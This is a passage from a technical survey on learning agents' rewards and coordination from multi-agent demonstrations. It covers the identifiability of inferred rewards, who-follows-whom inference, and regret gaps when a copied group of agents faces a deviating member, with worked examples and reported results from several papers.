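Language models can also do part of the work. Shi and colleagues' LIMP uses one to estimate how likely someone with given goals and beliefs is to take an action, so nobody has to program a planner for each new setting. On their questions about scenes such as Sarah and the book, LIMP clearly outperformed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading general models of 2024, but people scored almost perfectly.

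In *MetaMind* (2026), an agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own past behaviour, where it already knows them, and then applies the same model to others. This avoids collecting labelled data about every partner, but the agent will misread partners who act differently from itself. *NestRL* (2026), which trains AI teammates for people with reasoning up to level 2, has a related weakness because it assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner's reasoning, which they may not always do.

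## Whether demonstrations show who wants what and who follows whom

Inferring what Alice and Rob want from their movements requires assuming that the movements fit the true explanation better than the false ones. Cloning and MAGAIL do not need this assumption. If two explanations predict the same joint actions, copying those actions is correct under both, at least while the pair and the task stay the same. But predicting how Rob would act with a new partner requires knowing which explanation is true.

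*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data could single out the true explanation. More recordings of the same kind would fix a shortage of data, but not a lack of identifiability.

### A liking for the left or a wish to match Alice

Suppose again that Alice goes left 90% of the time and Rob 80%. The noisy-choice calculation explained Rob's behaviour by a wish to match Alice, worth 1.73 to him. But he may not care what Alice does and may simply like the left side. Let $\ell$ be the value of this liking, $v$ the value of a match, $q$ the probability that Alice goes left and $p$ the probability that Rob does. With $\beta$ set to 1,

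$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ell+(2q-1)\,v$$

Here $p=0.8$ and $q=0.9$, so $\ell+0.8\,v=1.386$. A pure wish to match ($\ell=0$, $v=1.73$), a pure liking for the left ($\ell=1.386$, $v=0$), and every mixture on the line between them fit equally well. With another million recordings of the same pair, we could estimate the 1.386 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which point on the line is correct.

A partner with different habits would. The table shows how often Rob goes left under three explanations. In the third, $\ell=0.62$ and $v=0.96$.

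| Alice goes left | Wish to match | Liking for left | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Suppose that Rob goes left in 16 of 20 games with a new partner. If the partner goes left half the time, this result is 47 times as likely if Rob only likes going left as it is if he only wants to match his partner. If the partner goes left only 10% of the time, it is about 17 million times as likely. With Alice, the original partner, the ratio would be exactly 1 after any number of games. The comparison works only once Rob knows the new partner's habits, so it excludes the first few games with each partner.

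Changing partners determines the ratio of $\ell$ to $v$, but their scale still depends on the value assumed for $\beta$.

### The set of rewards that fit an equilibrium

The ambiguity is worse if the agents never make mistakes. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that makes the recorded policies a Nash equilibrium. They begin with agents who always take the same action in the same state. When the other agents act as recorded, agent $i$'s reward must have the form

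$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,\mathbf a)$$

$P$ gives the probability of the next state. $V_i$ can be any function of the state, and becomes the agent's expected return from that state. $A_i$ is zero for the recorded action and can be any penalty of zero or more for the others. This leaves one free number for every state and another for every action the agent didn't take. Setting them all to zero makes the reward zero everywhere.

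An equilibrium puts no condition on the reward in cases where the other agents don't act as recorded. The lemma as printed extends the formula to these cases, but Freihaut and Ramponi's own example leaves the reward unconstrained there. In that example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They get 3 points each if both choose the stag, 1 each if both choose the hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Either matching choice is an equilibrium.

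If an observer only ever sees two hunters hunt the stag together, the observer can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. One feasible reward function gives each hunter 2 points for hunting the stag together, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for hunting the hare together. The stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting the hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Another feasible function gives 2 points to a hunter who takes the hare alone, −1 to one left alone with the stag, and −10 to each if both choose the hare. This adds equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. A planner that used either function to predict what happens when one hunter switches to the hare could be badly wrong.

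Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the reward function to fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out both examples, but it would require finding all the equilibria, and finding even one is generally intractable.

### What noise and separable rewards add

Noise helps because agents who sometimes choose the worse action reveal how much worse they think it is. Suppose the hunters have reliabilities $\beta$ of 0.5 and 1, and choose the stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. Let $x$ be what a hunter gains by choosing the stag when the other does, and $y$ what a hunter gains by choosing the hare when the other does. If both have the same payoff table, the first hunter's choices give one equation and the second hunter's another:

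$$0.89\,x-0.11\,y=\frac{\ln(0.78/0.22)}{0.5}\approx2.53,\qquad 0.78\,x-0.22\,y=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx2.09$$

The solution, $x\approx3$ and $y\approx1$, is correct. The method works because one hunter is more careful than the other, so they face partners with different habits, as Rob did in the table. If they were equally careful and chose the stag equally often, the two equations would be the same.

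In the stag hunt, an observer can learn only how a hunter's payoffs differ between its own actions, given the other hunter's action. Adding 10 points to a hunter's payoffs whenever the other chooses the stag changes neither hunter's choice, because neither controls the other's action. The observer therefore can't tell from their choices how much a hunter values the other choosing the stag.

In general, the choices reveal only an average over what the other agent does:

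$$\sum_{b}\pi_j(b\mid s)\,R_i(s,a,b)$$

In one state of the box game, each agent has six actions, so Rob's reward table has 36 entries, but his action probabilities provide only five equations. Freihaut and Ramponi also show that errors in the estimated probabilities matter most for rare actions. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest probability of any action, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. Careful agents are therefore hard to learn from, because their demonstrations contain little information about how they value the actions they rarely take.

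Freihaut and Ramponi treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis, but Alice and Rob's matching game had three noisy equilibria. Inferring payoffs from choices still works in such games, because the formula holds in whichever equilibrium the agents are in.

The ambiguity nearly disappears under the stronger assumption that rewards are *separable*, meaning that each agent's reward is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other agent's. Alice's action then changes the reward for each of Rob's actions by the same amount, so his action probabilities directly give the differences in reward between his actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, this determines the rewards for an agent's own actions up to an added constant.

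However, a wish to match is not separable. If a match is worth $v$ and a mismatch nothing, the two matching entries in Rob's table add up to $2v$ and the two mismatching entries to 0. In a separable table, these sums must be equal, so $v$ must be 0. Assuming separability would settle Rob's case by ruling out in advance that he wants to match.

### Rank conditions in competitive games

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* replaces separability with the more flexible assumption that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. For Rob, the features could be "he went left" and "the two matched", with weights $\ell$ and $v$.

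In a zero-sum game in which one player has $m$ actions and the other $n$, the first player's choices give $m-1$ equations and the second player's give $n-1$. The weights are unique if and only if these $m+n-2$ equations have *rank* $d$, meaning that $d$ of them are independent. For Rob with the original Alice, the coefficients of $\ell$ and $v$ are $(1,\,0.8)$. A second partner who also goes left 90% of the time adds an equation with the same coefficients, so the rank stays at 1. A partner who goes left half the time adds $(1,\,0)$, which raises the rank to 2 and determines both weights.

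When the rank is too low, the algorithm returns a range of possible weights instead of a single answer. It estimates the action probabilities from the recordings, then keeps every combination of weights that comes close enough to satisfying the equations and isn't too large. For Rob and the original Alice, the result would be a band around the line $\ell+0.8\,v=1.386$. With more data, the tolerance shrinks and the band would narrow to the line, but not to a single point.

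The paper tests both situations with 1,000 to 1,000,000 simulated pairs of actions. In the first game, the players have four and six actions, which gives eight equations for two weights. The estimated weights approach the true ones, with an error roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples. In the second game, both players have six actions, which gives ten equations for six weights. Too few of these equations are independent, so the estimates don't necessarily approach the true weights. The equilibrium computed from the estimated payoffs still approaches the true one, so a good match with the players' behaviour doesn't show that the payoffs are right.

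In games with several steps, the reward at one step is the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows, so the rank condition must hold at that step and every later one. The table shows average errors in a simulated six-step game with four states and five actions per player.

| Samples | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
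| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The paper presents these results as confirming that the reward estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as data accumulate. The equilibrium error supports this, since it fell by 66% with ten times as much data, close to the 68% that a $1/\sqrt N$ rate predicts. But the reward error fell by only 41%, and by just 8% when the data doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 samples, so it may be levelling off above zero.

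### Choosing partners to learn more

If the recordings leave several rewards possible, an observer can sometimes arrange better recordings. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who then gives a noisy best response. In this setting, the leader only has to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy.

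Suppose Alice leads, Rob sees her policy before he chooses, and she gains 2 points if they meet at the left box and 3 if they meet at the right one. If Rob wants to match her, he joins her 85% of the time at whichever box she always chooses, so she averages 2.55 points by always going right and 1.7 by always going left. If he just likes the left box, he goes there 80% of the time, so she averages 1.6 points by always going left and 0.6 by always going right. If she acts on the wrong explanation, she loses about a point per game, and she could never learn which explanation is right by watching Rob respond to the same 90% habit.

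Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single leader policy is informative enough for any method to guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss smaller than some fixed amount, however many responses the leader sees. In the example, Rob, the follower, has only two actions, so each policy of Alice's, the leader, gives only one equation for two unknowns.

Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy:

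1. Play a planned mixture of policies to get a first estimate of the follower's reward.
2. Find the policy whose response would reduce the remaining uncertainty most.
3. Play that policy, observe the response, update the estimate and return to step 2.

The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ further responses, and the researchers prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate in every game. In simulations of rangers patrolling against poachers, the algorithm did about as well as or better than every alternative, including some that could sample from an equilibrium the experimenters had computed for them.

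These guarantees cover one-step games with known features and a known noise level. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with several steps as an open problem. The guarantees also assume that the follower responds only to the current policy, but a poacher who realised the rangers were testing him could act against his own preferences for a while to mislead them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis vary the other agents instead. Suppose that Rob acts as if the left box were worth 2 points when he works with Alice, who values it at 4, and 1 point when he works with Carol, who values it at 0. Then his own value for the box must be 1, and his weight on the other person's reward must be 0.25. If we had seen him only with Alice, he could also have valued the box at 2 and given her reward no weight.

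In this calculation, we assumed we already knew what Alice and Carol want. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observers don't need to know this if they see every agent in two groups and the groups are different enough. The altruism levels are then exactly identifiable, and private rewards are identifiable up to a constant. "Different enough" is again a rank condition. Switching an agent from one set of partners to the other must change what tends to happen after the agent's actions, so a second partner who behaves like the first adds no information.

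They tested this in random three-player games with a pool of four agents. With the same total number of recordings, their main method had an altruism error of 0.024 when the recordings covered all four possible groups and 0.352 when they covered only one, where an error of 1 corresponds to random guessing. In their kitchen with three antisocial cooks, two of whom worked at a time, the error was 0.008 when the recordings covered every pair and 0.076 when they covered only one.

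Another of their methods, which assumes a noisy equilibrium, did almost as well with one group, with an error of 0.059 against 0.040. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what the data alone determine. A Bayesian method also uses starting probabilities for the rewards, and these can favour the right answer among several that fit the data equally well. The same method was less reliable in four-player games.

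### Three accounts of who follows whom

Even someone who knew that Alice and Rob usually go the same way might not know why. Suppose they both go left in 40% of recordings, both go right in 40%, and split up in the remaining 20%, half of the time in each direction. At least three stories fit these numbers exactly:

- Alice picks a side at random, and Rob follows her with probability 0.8.
- Rob picks a side at random, and Alice follows him with probability 0.8.
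- Both respond to a cue that the recording leaves out, such as a light that points left or right equally often. Each obeys it independently with probability $c$.

In the third story they agree if both obey the cue or both disobey it, so

$$c^2+(1-c)^2=0.8,\qquad c=\frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2}\approx0.887$$

In every story, an observer who sees Alice go left should expect Rob to go left with probability 0.8. But if Alice is made to go left, her move no longer carries any information about Rob or the cue.

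| Story | Rob goes left if we make Alice go left | Alice goes left if we make Rob go left |
|---|---|---|
| Rob follows Alice | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Alice follows Rob | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both follow a cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter can test whether Rob follows Alice by setting her choice. If he doesn't, setting his choice distinguishes between the other two explanations. The intervention must leave everything else unchanged, including what Rob believes. If he takes Alice's step as a sign of which box she wants, he must not find out that the experimenter chose that step.

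Who influences whom also affects the rewards an observer infers. MA-AIRL's model assumes that each agent responds to the other's actual choice. Since each agent matches the other four times out of five, the model would assign both a reward of $\ln4\approx1.386$ for matching. In the third story, though, neither cares about the other. A robot that replaced Alice and relied on this reward would go to the right-hand box and expect Rob to join it, while he went wherever the light pointed.

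### What timing can and cannot show

Recordings usually show the order of events, which can help show who follows whom. *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements* (2020) points out that information takes time to travel from leader to follower, so the follower's movements should match the leader's after a delay. *Quantification of collective behaviour via causality analysis* (2021), a study of six fish, uses this delay to test a proposed leader and follower. The test counts a match between the follower's present movement and the leader's past movement as support, a match with the leader's future movement as evidence against, and a simultaneous match as neutral.

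If Rob turned before Alice moved, he can't have been reacting to that move. But if he turned after she moved, that is weaker evidence that he was reacting to her. Suppose both follow the light, and Alice reacts after one second and Rob after two. Rob's movements then lag behind hers just as they would if he were following her. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) warns that a delayed statistical link can appear without any direct influence.

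Researchers often use *transfer entropy* to reduce this risk. It measures how much one agent's past improves the prediction of another's next move, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. They have used it to study leaders and followers among bats and to trace influence between handball players. It accounts for Rob's own habits but not for a light that the recording leaves out. In the example, each game has a new cue, and seeing Alice's earlier move raises the probability of predicting Rob's correctly from 0.5 to 0.8. The transfer entropy is therefore 0.28 bits whether he follows her or only reacts more slowly to the same light.

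Movements can also be linked for reasons that have little to do with leadership. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (2018) describes a simulated group in which each animal follows at most one other, but all of them avoid collisions. Most algorithms for detecting influence get the chain of leaders wrong, because avoiding collisions also makes the animals' positions informative about one another. Alice and Rob could cause the same error by stepping around each other in a narrow passage.

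Anticipation causes the opposite problem. If Rob knows that Alice always fetches the left box after lunch, he may get there first to help her. He moves before she does, so the fish test would count against the idea that he follows her. But his intent depends on hers, since he would go elsewhere if he expected her to want something else. So the order of actions doesn't have to match the order in which intents influence each other.

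Some methods recover the direction of influence by assuming more about how agents interact. *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks* (2024) fits a model in which influence passes between agents along weighted links. In a simulated group of 20 agents with two leaders, it identified the network accurately from a large sample, such as one of size 100. But the simulated agents moved according to the assumed model. If they had also responded to an outside signal, the method might have attributed the signal's effect to links between them. *Framework for Inferring Leadership Dynamics of Complex Movement from Time Series* (2021) takes a more cautious approach, identifying who starts a group's movements but leaving to future work whether they cause the others to follow.

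The same problem affects BTIL, which models Rob's next subgoal as depending on Alice's recorded action. If both respond to a supervisor's unrecorded call, BTIL can learn that Rob changes his target when Alice steps left. This pattern would help predict Rob from recordings of the same team, but a robot could not rely on it to change his target by stepping left.

### Hidden subgoals without names

Models with hidden subgoals are ambiguous even with only one agent. A learner without labels may find that Rob has a "state 1" and a "state 2", but the data don't show which of them means "fetch the left-hand box", because swapping the two numbers throughout the model changes no prediction. Five subgoals can be numbered in 120 ways.

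This ambiguity is harmless for a system that only copies movements. A more serious one is that models with different content can fit equally well. Suppose Rob's steps are independent of one another and 62% of them go left. Perhaps he chooses a new target before every step, wants the left one 70% of the time, and steps towards his target with probability 0.8:

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$$

Rob may want the left target 62% of the time and never misstep, or he may want it a different share of the time and sometimes misstep. No number of unlabelled recordings can separate these models. But if Rob marks his target in some of the games, we can count how often he steps towards it. This would help a coach, since a player who keeps changing his mind needs different help from one who keeps misstepping.

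Longer recordings help if targets last for many steps, because an isolated step in the wrong direction then looks like a slip. Even so, learning without labels is partly circular, because IDIL fits its model to subgoals that the same model filled in. Its convergence guarantee applies only to the mismatch with this filled-in data. Seo and Unhelkar note that a stronger guarantee is possible if every demonstration is labeled.

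Good performance doesn't show that the subgoals are real either. Seo and Unhelkar also ran IDIL on simulated walking robots whose demonstrations had no known changes of intent, and gave it four possible intents anyway. For a two-legged walker, it earned a return of 5,249, compared with 5,185 for IQ-Learn, which doesn't model intents, and 5,274 for the demonstrators. The extra variable did no harm here, but the intents IDIL learned may not match any that the demonstrators had.

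For this reason, the accuracy figures for both IDIL and DTIL depend on partial labels, but labels alone are not enough. In the task with three landmarks, IDIL identified 93% of subgoals correctly, compared with 44% for an adversarial method with the same labels and 64% for the version of IDIL that learned everything as one function.

### Observations that would settle the matter

Researchers could distinguish most of these explanations by designing the box game recordings to test them. Alice would follow a script that chose her box at random in each game, so that no hidden cue could influence her choice. If Rob still tended to go to the same side, he would be responding to her. The script would send her left 90% of the time in some blocks of games, and 50% or 10% in others, to distinguish Rob's preference for the left from a wish to match her. Scripting Rob's choices instead would show whether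 people in Alice's position follow him.

Changing the environment would help test why one agent wants to match another. Rob may want to join Alice because the boxes are too heavy for one person, or because he likes company. With heavy boxes, both reasons produce the same behaviour. If the boxes were light enough for him to carry alone, only the second reason would still make him follow her.

Finally, Rob would mark his target in some of the games. These labels would provide names for the learned subgoals and show how often he makes mistakes. They would not show why he chose a target, so they can't replace the scripted partners.

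Learning a person's motives would require recording that person in many of these games. Seo and Unhelkar's human data contain an average of only two box games per person, and researchers usually pool such recordings. Suppose half of the players only want to match Alice and half only like going left. With a partner who goes left half the time, the pooled players go left in 65% of games, as would a single person with some of each motive. With a partner who goes left 10% of the time, the pooled players go left in 50% of games and the single person in 46%, which are still hard to tell apart. Twenty games with one player would usually show which kind of person he is.

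## Whether a copied group holds up when one member deviates

Matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure preserves every agent's return only while all the agents keep to the copied behaviour. If one agent deviates, the others may have to act in situations the demonstrations don't contain.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier version's recommendations. If the new app copies the old one accurately, drivers who follow its recommendations will be as well off as before. But a busy driver may ignore a long route, and how well that works for him depends on where the app then sends everyone else.

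### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues treat such an app as a *mediator*, which privately recommends an action to each agent at each step. Let $\sigma$ be the learned mediator's policy and $\sigma_E$ the demonstrated one, and let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward over $H$ steps if everyone obeys. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses through the copying:

$$\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

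A *deviation* $\phi_i$ is a rule that tells agent $i$ when to replace a recommended action with another, such as "take the motorway whenever the app says to take the back road". Its return is $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ if it follows this rule while all the others obey. The mediator's *regret* is the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone:

$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

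The *regret gap* is $\mathcal R(\sigma)-\mathcal R(\sigma_E)$. Suppose a driver could save at most 2 minutes by ignoring the old app and at most 9 by ignoring the new one. The regret gap is then 7 minutes, even if the trip takes exactly as long as before for every driver who follows the app.

If the regret is zero, the group is in a *correlated equilibrium*. For example, a mediator could toss a coin and send both Alice and Rob to the left box or both to the right one. When Rob hears "left", he knows that Alice heard it too, so he can only lose by going right. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another.

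Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from deviating into three parts:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)=\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)}_{\text{copy against original, after deviating}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain against the original}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{loss if all obey}}$$

Ordinary imitation makes the last part small. The middle part depends only on the demonstrators, so the learner can't change it. The first part compares how the deviating agent fares among the copies with how it would have fared among the demonstrators. To control it, the learner has to know how the demonstrators would have responded to the deviation.

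With a single agent, nobody else can respond, and the regret gap equals the value gap. This is why research on single demonstrators didn't need to distinguish the two.

### An exact copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match the demonstrators perfectly and still have a large regret gap. Suppose Alice and Rob play a ten-step game with a shared reward, and each has three buttons. If both press button 1 at the start, they enter a main corridor, where they earn nothing. If Alice presses 2 and Rob presses 1, they enter a side room. If they press the same buttons again there, they reach a second corridor, where they earn 1 point per step. Every other combination leads to the main corridor.

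| | Demonstrators | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | both press 1 | both press 1 |
| In the side room | both press 3 | both press 1 |
| Total reward if both obey | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward if Alice presses 2 both times | 0 | 8 |

The demonstrators never enter the side room, so the recordings don't show what they would do there. The copied group's occupancy measure is identical to theirs, and its value gap is zero under every possible reward function. With the original Rob, Alice can't gain by deviating from the demonstrated behaviour, because he would press 3 in the side room. But with the copied Rob, she gains 8 points by deviating. In a game of $H$ steps, the regret gap is $H-2$, so it would be 98 for 100 steps. More recordings would not reduce it, since none of them would include the side room.

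Because the reward is shared, Alice's deviation also helps Rob, so this is an odd kind of failure. The failure is more worrying if the game is changed so that Rob loses a point for every point Alice gains. The demonstrators still have no reason to deviate, but Alice can now take 8 points from the copied Rob.

Letting the copies practise doesn't solve the problem, because MAGAIL's discriminators have no recorded behaviour from the side room to compare with what the agents do if they enter it during training.

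### MALICE and BLADES

Tang and colleagues offer two remedies, which differ in how they find out what the demonstrators would do after a deviation. Both assume that the game is *recoverable*, meaning that a single unexpected step changes an agent's expected total reward by at most $u$ if the demonstrators carry on as usual afterwards. If one wrong move can cause a crash that ends the game, $u$ can be as large as about $H$.

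The first remedy, MALICE, needs recordings that cover every state. Let $\beta$ be the smallest share of time that the demonstrators spend in any state. Ordinary joint cloning now has a guarantee too, but a weak one. An average error of 0.1% over the recordings can hide an error of 10% in a state that makes up 1% of them, and a deviating agent could go to that state in every game. MALICE therefore gives more weight to errors in states that a deviation would make common:

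1. For each agent and each possible deviation, work out how often the current copy would visit each state if that agent deviated.
2. Divide this by how often the demonstrators visited the state, and multiply the cloning error there by the result.
3. Take the agent and deviation with the largest total error, and adjust the policy to reduce it.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

If 1% of the recorded steps take place in the side room, but a deviating Alice would spend 10% of her steps there, errors in that room count ten times as much when she deviates as they do in the recordings.

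BLADES needs an expert who can answer questions, but it doesn't need this coverage. It runs the current copy with each possible deviation, asks the expert what it would recommend in the states that come up, adds the answers to the data and trains again. In the example, one question about the side room would show that Rob should press 3. An old navigation app could answer such questions because it is a program, but a football team could hardly say what it would have done in thousands of situations that never occurred.

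The table gives the guarantees up to constant factors, with $\varepsilon$ for the imitation error.

| Method | Value gap | Regret gap | Needed to bound the regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloning | $\varepsilon H^2$ | $\varepsilon uH/\beta$ | recordings of every state |
| Joint inverse reinforcement learning | $\varepsilon H$ | $\varepsilon uH/\beta$ | recordings of every state, all reward functions allowed |
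| MALICE | | $\varepsilon uH$ | recordings of every state |
| BLADES | | $\varepsilon uH$ | an expert who answers questions |

With $H=10$, $u=2$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=0.01$, the bound on the regret gap is 2 for cloning and 0.02 for MALICE. This comparison overstates MALICE's advantage, because MALICE's $\varepsilon$ is the reweighted error. Making that error small takes more data, since rare states have few recorded examples.

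Tang and colleagues call their algorithms idealised and report no experiments. Both algorithms check every deviation separately, which is impossible even in the button game. Alice has 27 ways to respond to the three possible recommendations in one state, so across 19 states she has about $10^{27}$ possible deviations.

### Which states the recordings must cover

Requiring recordings of every state is strict, since nobody would ever want to reach some of them. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) relaxed this requirement for two-player zero-sum games in which the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium. It measured coverage by dividing how often a deviating player would visit a state by how often that state appears in the recordings. If the player could reach a state every time but it appears in 1% of the recordings, the ratio is 100. If it appears in none, the ratio is infinite.

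The result depends on which deviations count. Let $C_E$ be the largest ratio when the deviating player uses a best response to the demonstrated opponent. Let $C_{\max}$ be the largest ratio when the player can use a best response to any opponent, including a flawed copy. If $C_E$ is infinite, no learner that has only recordings can succeed. If $C_{\max}$ is finite, cloning works with enough data. These two results left open whether a finite $C_E$ is enough.

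*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows that a copied group may not hold up when one member deviates. The proof uses a game with only three states, adapted here with Alice and Rob as opponents. The game lasts ten steps. In the first, Rob chooses either a quiet room, where nothing happens, or a gaming table, where he and Alice play for the other nine steps. At the table, each picks left or right. If their picks differ, Rob wins 0.5 points from Alice. If they match, she wins 0.3 points from him on one side and 1 point on the other.

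If a match on the left pays 0.3, Alice can avoid losing by picking left between 62.5% and 66.7% of the time. If a match on the right pays 0.3, she has to pick left between 33.3% and 37.5% of the time. She can come out slightly ahead in either case, so Rob chooses the quiet room. The recordings are therefore the same for both sets of payoffs and contain nothing about the table.

A copied Alice has to guess, and no guess is safe in both cases. The best she can do is toss a coin, which lets Rob win 0.1 points per step, or 0.9 over nine steps. Going to the table is a good choice for Rob against the copy, but $C_E$ doesn't count it because it would have been a mistake against the real Alice.

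Freihaut and colleagues measure *exploitability*, the sum of the most each of the two players could gain by deviating from the learned policies. They prove that for every learner that uses only recordings, there is a game with rewards between −1 and 1 and a finite $C_E$ in which the learner's expected exploitability is at least $(H-1)/60$, however much data it has. If $C_{\max}$ is finite, the hardest games require on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings to reach an exploitability of $\varepsilon$. Cloning needs a number proportional to $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, times factors for the size of the game. Both numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so no method that uses only recordings can have a slower growth rate than cloning as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

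Simulations of the three-state game agreed with this. Cloning became more exploitable as coverage of the third state fell, although $C_E$ stayed the same. $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even in a small grid game, so someone who wants to clone a group usually can't check beforehand whether cloning is safe.

### Exploring first, then cloning

With an expert who answers questions, coverage is no longer a limit. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm, MAIL-WARM, creates the missing recordings:

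1. Let the expert play for Alice, and train Rob to reach each state at each time step, with a reward of 1 for getting there. His real rewards play no part in this.
2. Record new games in which the expert still plays for Alice and Rob uses a randomly chosen policy from step 1.
3. Clone Alice from these recordings.
4. Swap the roles and do the same for Rob.

Rob has already gone nearly everywhere he can go, so the copied Alice has seen what to do wherever a deviation might take her. The algorithm needs one training problem per state and time step, not one per deviation.

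The bound on the number of questions to the expert grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted exploitability, compared with $1/\varepsilon^8$ for MURMAIL, the algorithm in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 256. Because of its other factors, the bound is still roughly $2\times10^{16}$ questions, leaving out constants, for a game with 72 states, four actions and ten steps at an exploitability of 0.1.

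The method can work with far less. Freihaut and colleagues tested it on a three-by-three grid with those 72 states, where the first of two players to reach a corner wins a point from the other. A solver supplied the equilibrium policies. Cloning remained exploitable no matter how many samples it had, but it was less exploitable when the demonstrators mixed several equilibria and so visited more states. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both became less exploitable with more questions, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer of them.

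### Coverage measured over features

These results treat all states as unrelated, but a player who has never seen a particular state may have seen similar ones. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study *linear Markov games*, in which a list of known features describes each state and action. When the other players act as demonstrated, a player's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state must be weighted sums of these features.

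Coverage then concerns combinations of features. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the average feature vector that a deviating player would produce at some step, and let $\Lambda$ be the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the recordings of that step. The coefficient that replaces $C_{\max}$ is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi}$$

Suppose half of the recorded steps have the features $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$, and a deviation leads to a new state with the features $(0.6,0.8)$. The coefficient is infinite when measured over states, because the new state never appears in the recordings, but only 1.41 when measured over features, because the recordings cover both features well. If only 1% of recorded steps had the second feature, the feature coefficient would be 8.0, and if none did, it would be infinite.

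Good features have to connect new states to recorded ones while preserving the differences that matter. If every state had the same features, the coefficient would be 1, its lowest possible value, but the features couldn't describe any game in which actions affect what happens next. The guarantee for cloning also assumes that policies built from the features can come arbitrarily close to the demonstrated equilibrium.

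In the same grid game, cloning with a separate feature for each state and action reproduced its training data perfectly but stayed exploitable. Cloning with 80 features that describe similarities between states did the same. Exploitability fell to zero when cloning used features from a linear neural network. Similar-looking features can therefore differ greatly in how well they generalise, and the designer may not know in advance which will work.

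Viano and colleagues also give an interactive algorithm. It rewards the exploring player for reaching combinations of features that the data cover poorly, so the number of queries depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In the grid game, it reduced exploitability towards zero with both feature sets that had failed under cloning.

A neural-network version also succeeded in noughts and crosses, where cloning failed. In Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win, a perfect solver acted as the expert. The table shows how often the learned first player won.

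| Opponent | Interactive learner | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the learner | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Asking the expert clearly helps, but the interactive learner still won only about a fifth of its games against an opponent trained to beat it, whereas a perfect copy would have won them all.

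### What a known imitation error guarantees

Developers can often measure how closely a copy matches its demonstrators but not how exploitable it is. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask what the closeness of the match implies about exploitability.

If the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, a copy that matches their states and actions exactly can't be exploited. Matching only the states is not enough, even if the demonstrators visit every state. In one example, two agents earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step if they both choose the first action. If they always choose different actions, they visit each state just as often but lose a point per step. A method that learned only from the agents' states couldn't distinguish these two behaviors.

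If the copy has a small error rather than none, it would be useful to compute its lowest possible exploitability. Bergerault and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method, even in one-step games with known payoffs.

An upper limit is easy to compute if every demonstrator has a *dominant strategy*, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. For $n$ agents and discount factor $\gamma$,

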